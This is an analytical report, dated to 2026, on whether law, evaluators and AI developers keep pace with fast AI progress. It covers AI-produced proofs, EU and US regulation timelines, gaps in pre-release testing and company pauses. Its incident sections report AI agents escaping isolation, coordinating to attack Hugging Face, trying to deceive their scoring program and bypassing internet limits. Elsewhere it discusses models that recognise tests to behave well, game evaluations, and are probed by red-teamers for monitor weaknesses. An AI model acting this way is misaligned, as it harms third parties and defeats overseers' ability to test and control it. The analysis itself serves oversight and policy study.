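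The Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling the release of more than 700 files at once a show of power rather than scholarship and asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that leaving them alone would protect mathematicians' careers without helping the public. He also thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better and slow AI development. His argument against leaving open problems alone is convincing, but it doesn't address Sundararajan's complaint about who has to check the solutions.

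Many mathematicians were less alarmed in July, when Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them at their international congress in Philadelphia for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. AI had helped many of them in limited ways, most often by finding methods in unfamiliar fields. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories while AI worked out technical details. But Jacob Tsimerman, who also won the medal that year, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon and was joining OpenAI's safety team. The interviews predate the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release, so some of the optimists may have changed their minds.

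A similar disagreement at Caltech ended in a compromise. Students had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. Critics warned in an open letter that the event would produce a flood of poor papers and that the companies would take credit for students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that after Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the two sides together, they agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. Teams would work for 40 hours, and some would then spend two months revising their proofs with mentors. Both companies had left by then, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao took over their support. The new format gives students the job of making proofs that people can follow, which the October release left to others.

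### Who is harmed by an unchecked proof

A backlog of unread proofs is mostly harmless to people outside mathematics. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some to become useful once people understand them. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate consequences for engineers, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and real fluids are made of molecules. If a proof in the backlog turns out to be wrong, the error mainly harms mathematicians who have built on it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew two manuscripts because they depended on a third.

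Cryptography is an exception, since it protects payments and private messages. Shortly before OpenAI's August release, Anthropic reported that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, using about $100,000 of computing. An attacker can use a working method before any referee has reviewed it. If AI models claimed to find weaknesses faster than defenders could check the claims, each correct but unchecked claim would describe a security hole that someone else might find first.

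The year's events therefore support the claim that AI can produce work faster than people can read it, but they are weak evidence that this is dangerous. A published proof has no effect until somebody uses it, and OpenAI could withdraw three faulty manuscripts in a day with little harm. By contrast, nobody could undo the attack in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Mathematicians also had an advantage that most overseers lack, because an expert had written an official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 and anyone could compare the Lean version with it. Programmers can use Lean to verify software too, but someone first has to specify exactly what the software should and should not do. If a company had an AI model write the program, the specification and the proof that the two agree, Lean could accept the proof even if the specification left out a rule that the company's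 customers depend on.

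## How long laws and regulators have taken

The lag in governing AI developers is easier to measure than the lag in checking proofs, because governments record the dates of their decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to fine developers of frontier models under that law in August 2026, more than five years later. But lawmakers chose part of that delay, and only the unavoidable part supports step 3 of the argument, which holds that people and procedures set the speed of oversight.

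### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states added general-purpose AI to their own draft in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left most of the details for later. The European Parliament proposed fuller duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation, and Parliament and the member states did not agree on binding rules until December.

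The table lists these steps alongside AI progress in mathematics at the time. The dates from 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step in EU law | AI in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Best score on the MATH benchmark is 6.9% |
| December 2022 | Governments add general-purpose AI to their draft | Best score on MATH is at least 50.3% |
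| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final terms | GPT-4 has scored 92% on school word problems |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Google DeepMind has just announced a silver-medal olympiad score |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | Two companies reached gold-medal scores the month before |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI published ten research results the day before |
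| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products | Unknown |

The legal steps in the first five rows took a little over four years, and enforcement took another year. Negotiation took nearly 32 of the 63 months between the proposal and the Commission's new powers, and the final votes and publication took almost eight more. The remaining two years were grace periods that lawmakers wrote into the Act. Developers had no duties under the general-purpose rules in the first year, and the Commission couldn't enforce those duties in the second.

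The lag is shorter if measured from the release of ChatGPT, when the public first used a powerful general-purpose model. The duties began 32 months after that release, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months. This is probably the fairer measure for frontier models, since nobody had proposed rules for them in April 2021.

During the Act's second year, developers had to tell the Commission if they were building one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its risks. Most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice that explains how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now also demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data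 Advisor, 2026).

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before those powers began. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was planning formal proceedings for December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings would then begin five or six months after the attack.

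Part of the difficulty is finding out what happened, a problem that a faster legislature would not have solved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies do report incidents, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

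Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that developers are still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during a test but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies may challenge that reading in court, which would add to the delay.

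### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The rules that the EU postponed in 2026 mostly concern high-risk systems rather than frontier models. A high-risk system might screen job applicants, decide who gets a loan, or control part of a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028, a year later than before. The deadlines for frontier models did not change, so the postponement is better evidence about European institutions in general than about the oversight of those models.

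Lawmakers gave procedural reasons in the amendment's preamble. The technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so was the appointment of the national authorities that would enforce the rules, which member states were supposed to complete by August 2025. A company that sells hiring software could therefore have faced a legal duty with no agreed way to meet it and no national authority to ask for guidance.

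But there was also an economic motive. When the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, approved the amendment in June 2026, a Cypriot minister called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The statement, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the amendment to a campaign that European leaders began in 2024 to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Late standards made a postponement easier to defend, but they didn't require one of 16 months. The EU could have kept the original date and enforced the rules leniently for the first year.

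The postponement took about eight months, compared with more than 39 for the original Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules were due to start. Postponing a duty is easier than creating one, and the August deadline gave everyone a reason to hurry. But lawmakers also used the amendment to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. The EU's procedures evidently allow it to act much faster than it did on the original Act, at least on a narrow subject.

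### American states and Congress

California acted faster than the EU, but its first attempt failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. He objected that it singled out expensive models even if they weren't used for anything risky. A year later, after two companies had achieved gold-medal scores at the olympiad, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

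SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced in California. The legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, so about half of the 23 months was due to the veto rather than to legislative procedure.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the gold medals. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. She signed it in December, the same month a DeepSeek model scored 86% on the Putnam competition. The law takes effect in January 2027, almost four months after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028.

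Some federal politicians have tried to remove state AI rules before passing any of their own. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt to limit those laws, through a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. This effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

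That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk.

Congressional procedure then slowed the draft. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills by subject because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the safety rules for frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House Science Committee approved its share of the package over the summer, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the floor and the FRONTIER Act hadn't had a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills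 Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Other politicians weren't in a hurry to regulate AI. Shortly after Amodei and other company heads called for slower development, Trump described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before it broke for the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House leaders could have extended the session if they had wanted a law.

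The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain. By early December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models or report incidents.

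### The White House accord and talks with China

The president can act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to:

1. monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, in training and in use
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works
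3. bring in an independent outside auditor
4. have a committee of independent board members review what the auditors find

Nothing obliges them to follow through. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have gone from signature to working controls in four months, far less time than any of the statutes took. They will also have largely decided for themselves what counts as adequate.

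The Super Intelligence Force, a separate government group that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord, which relies on companies to police themselves, with Trump's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

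International talks have also produced arrangements without binding rules. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected the two governments to compare ways of testing models before release.

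The channel may have to wait for domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. If he is right, the delay in Congress could also delay the channel, because a government can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

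### Institutions that started within months

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in about half a year. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on frontier models with £100 million to spend. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, originally called the AI Safety Institute.

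Ministers created the institute inside an existing department, so they didn't need a new statute. They gave it a narrow task, mainly to test models and study their risks, and it recruited people who already knew how to do this, some of them from AI companies. It didn't have to settle who would be liable for an accident or which uses of AI to ban, questions that took up much of the EU's negotiations. But the institute depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and it can't block a release unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power.

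The EU has used the same shortcut. In January 2024, six months before the AI Act came into force, the Commission created its AI Office by its own decision (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also took less than a year. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, consulted companies, researchers and campaign groups, and published the final version in July 2025. They missed the legal deadline by about ten weeks but finished three weeks before developers' duties took effect. Technical specialists led the drafting, and they only had to explain how developers could meet duties the law had already set.

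The code is weaker evidence of speed than the British institute, because it depends on an Act that took 39 months to come into force. Lawmakers also acknowledge in the 2026 amendment that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect". A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but can try to show that it complies in another way.

Both examples suggest that governments can hire experts and write technical guidance in months. Giving someone the legal power to compel a developer takes longer. The British institute lacks that power, and the code relies on the Act for it.

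### Delay that lawmakers chose

The table groups the main delays by cause. The categories are rough because politicians can deliberately use slow procedure to delay a law.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the EU AI Act | Nearly 32 months | Procedure, with some political resistance |
| Final EU votes and publication | Almost 8 months | Procedure |
| Grace periods before EU enforcement | 24 months | Choice |
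| Postponing rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | Both |
| California's year between the veto and SB 53 | 12 months | Choice |
| From passage of the RAISE Act to its start | About 18 months | Mostly choice |
| Federal safety law in the United States | Unfinished | Both |

Negotiation and formal steps took about 40 of the 63 months before the EU could enforce its rules for frontier models. That is long enough to support step 3, because scores on a new benchmark can rise from 5% to near 100% in 14 months. The other two years were grace periods, which don't support step 3 in the same way because lawmakers could have shortened them without changing how the EU makes laws.

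Knowing why the law was late helps predict the next delay, though the reason may not matter to someone harmed by an AI system in the meantime. If procedure caused the delay, a government that wants to move faster needs different procedures, such as ones that let a regulator update technical rules. If politicians are choosing to wait, those reforms won't help much, but a serious accident or an election might change their minds quickly.

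Choosing to wait can also be sensible. Developers need time to build the monitoring a law requires, and Amodei himself thought in 2023 and 2024 that nobody yet knew enough to write good testing rules. A grace period is a mistake only if the harm it allows is worse than the problems rushed compliance would cause.

Chosen delay could also support the argument, though less directly. If companies can always persuade politicians that new rules will make them lose the race against a rival country, governments may choose to wait every time, and the result would look much like slow procedure. The Council's concern with competitiveness fits this pattern. But the Senate's 99–1 vote and the ban on AI-generated sexual images don't, so governments don't always give in to pressure to wait.

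### Whether earlier rules would have worked

A rule's date is not enough to tell whether an earlier rule would have prevented any harm. If the EU had passed the Commission's original draft of the AI Act in 18 months, the law would have been ready in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and would have had no rules for the model behind it. Lawmakers would then have had to start on an amendment. The long negotiation delayed the Act but gave them time to notice that the draft had left out the most important new kind of AI.

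The Hugging Face attack is just as hard to interpret. It happened even though the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for 11 months and California's law for six, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice. The Commission might have prevented the attack if it had been able to inspect models and impose fines a year earlier. But the agents escaped from an internal test, which the Act may not cover, and even OpenAI didn't realise at first what they were doing.

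Comparing developers who were subject to the rules with similar ones who weren't would be more informative. But the leading American companies all offer their models in both California and Europe, so the same laws apply to nearly all of them. Chinese developers work under different laws, but they also differ in their models, their customers and how much they disclose, so a difference in reported incidents wouldn't show which law worked better.

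## How developers and evaluators have kept up with their own models

Developers can test a model, monitor it or stop training it without a new law. Their staff see each model first, so if anyone can keep up with frontier models, they should be able to. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders review their work. In 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

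### Why tests before release miss dangers

The evaluation gap exists partly because models become too capable for the tests to measure. OpenAI's models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached the end of METR's scale. In both cases, the testers learned only that the models were at least that capable.

Another cause is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If they run 50 tests, they have a 36% chance of seeing none at all, compared with about half a percent if the model couldn't recognise tests. Several hundred tests would solve the problem in this example, but no number of tests would help if the model recognised all of them.

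Bengio and colleagues also report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. A model might make the scoring program record a success without doing the task, so its score would overstate its ability. If a model recognises a test and hides what it can do, its score would be too low. A tester who suspects both can't simply adjust the score up or down.

Short testing periods make rare faults hard to find. A model that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without doing it. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times.

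Outside evaluators often have to fit their work to a developer's release date. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Its more thorough reviews take months. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, according to dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic may have heard METR's opinion before the public did.

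The reviews have found faults. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey to conclude that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A developer that reviewed only its own work might have missed these problems or had little reason to mention them.

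Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar delay with Astra. It ran the model in a simulation without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and in 29.2% of runs Astra attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*), 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. The public version has safeguards and refuses advanced cyber requests, so these results indicate what the model might do if the safeguards failed.

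All these tests are meant to find dangers before a model is released. But METR warned in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. The 2026 incidents happened inside companies, several of them during tests.

### How long companies took to notice

The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They also looked for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

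The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The table compares this case with three others from the same year. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and the dates for OpenAI's later cases come from September reports by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

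| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
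| An OpenAI agent in training gets around limits on its internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

In the Anthropic case, up to four months passed between the first breach and disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, so its July announcement was incomplete. OpenAI's last case is more encouraging because the company stopped the training run and told the public within five days.

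The nine-day delay still left OpenAI time to change how it trained its next generation of models, because a new generation takes months to arrive. But the July attack lasted three days and had been over for a week by the time OpenAI knew whose agents were involved, so only faster detection would have limited the damage.

These delays are probably also longer than they look, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. An incident that takes a company two years to find will be missing from the table until then. Four cases are too few to show whether companies are getting faster.

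Companies rely on monitoring systems to detect this kind of behaviour, and outsiders have tested some of them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system. In October, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found weaknesses that METR had not known about. It is good that the companies allowed these tests, but the OpenAI exercise took place three months after the Hugging Face attack, so serious gaps remained even after the company had good reason to look for them.

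### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These delays matter more if models improve faster. A 16-week review leaves 16 weeks of progress unexamined. If progress doubles in speed, those weeks bring as much change as 32 did before. Many people in the industry think progress is speeding up because AI models now help build their successors, a process they call *recursive self-improvement*. In its full form, a model would design and train its successor without human help, which current models can't do.

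The companies' own figures show heavy use of AI but don't directly measure how much faster research has become. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. In September, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to judge this. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought the amount of AI-written code showed only that the tool was helpful. A company can write much more code without improving its models any faster.

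In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and one person's speed is not the company's. Even if the figure were right, the company's work could speed up much less, because some tasks, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, take as long as before. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, a 100-day project would take about 50 days (45 for the unchanged work and about five for the rest), which is only twice as fast.

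Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite and gave a best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it made Anthropic seem well below its own benchmark when it was close to it.

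METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data from August to October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

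The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

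METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If progress is now twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is substantial but far less than 12 times.

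Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR admits that the public has to rely too much on its judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

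People who looked only at public information had good reasons to doubt an acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Revenue growth is also hard to interpret. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company sped up.

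Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation it published with Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, largely because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Zvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could believe that the pace had hardly changed. He also says that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration.

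Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the evidence comes from one company and one kind of task. The index favours work that a program can check, and METR acknowledges that this may exaggerate progress on other work. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. It is more certain that the companies hold the newest evidence and that outside experts can see it only by invitation.

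### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out Astra six days after restarting that run.

OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September. It stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, meaning work in which the models operate other software, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Press Trust of India links the decision to the agent that got around internet limits on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to the earlier probing of government websites. OpenAI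 said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when they were good enough.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the clearest case in which a test before release found a dangerous tendency and the developer acted on it, so the evaluation gap evidently doesn't make such tests useless. But the delay was short. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. The successor may have been much safer, but seven weeks gave outside evaluators little time to find out.

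In February, before the incidents, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, inadequate safeguards would not lead to a pause unless Anthropic also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic nevertheless halted external cybersecurity evaluations in the summer and, for several weeks, paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A company that stops a risky test also loses the information the test would have provided.

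Some employees thought their companies were doing far too little. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that one of the company's safety leaders had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. It adds that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, soon published almost the same diagnosis as Coxon but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

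### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei said he changed his mind about the pace of AI development because AI had begun to speed it up and because of the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the attack did little damage only because the agents weren't more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar goals could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at that timescale, but he is right that the harm from an attack depends on the attackers' ability as well as their intentions, so an attack that does little damage can still be a serious warning.

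He had rejected calls to slow down in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study those problems. Trying to study them in those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, he wrote. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

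Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, and democratic countries would jointly limit the pace of progress and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first part, outside access. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk directly to employees. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information. It promised not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

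Embedded evaluators could shorten the delays in outside review, because they would not have to negotiate access for each new model. They could also check whether a company was keeping a promise to pause, which outsiders can't otherwise see. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have such evaluators, and the White House accord encourages similar steps elsewhere. But Zvi says neither company gives them the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. METR's report shows how much such limits can matter. METR worked under a separate arrangement and stated its conclusions freely, but the company still removed most of the key evidence.

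In November Amodei proposed rules that would make these practices compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and developers can build it safely. Zvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to believe developers can build it safely, and doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out if they couldn't.

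Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports these figures and Amodei's comparison of the limit to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model, even if models get faster at building their successors. Suppose one model takes 90 days to build its successor, and each later model needs half as long as the one before. The steps take 90 days, 45, 22½ and so on, and their total never reaches 180 days, so in theory any number of generations could follow one another within six months. Real training runs can't shrink without limit, but people could still have less and less time to examine each model. A 60-day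 wait would limit a year to at most six generations, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. That would allow 26 generations a year. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every month or two, so 14 days is less than half the usual interval. The longer wait that Amodei wants from Congress would last at least about as long as that interval.

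The wait would not limit how large a step each new model could be. A developer could also use its previous model to build the next one, once that model's wait was over. The exception for safety research could become a loophole, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. An embedded evaluator would have to judge whether a model's work was safety research.

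OpenAI has suggested a different basis for a limit. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published the *perplexity* of its models over time and proposed that companies use it to measure their pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies could compare this number long after ordinary benchmarks saturate, provided they all used the same text. But perplexity describes *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the progress in mathematics came from the reinforcement learning that follows.

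Some critics think the proposals would give power to the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has a plan to control AI but not the officials who could shut it down. He also expects such rules to protect the large companies, which can afford many lawyers. The waiting period would bind those companies most, since they train the frontier models, but audits and reports could become a barrier for new competitors.

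### Which measures are in force

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had gone further than it promised in September. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. He said no incident prompted the delay. The company has also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

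| Measure | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | In force until at least January |
| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | In force, with no fixed end |
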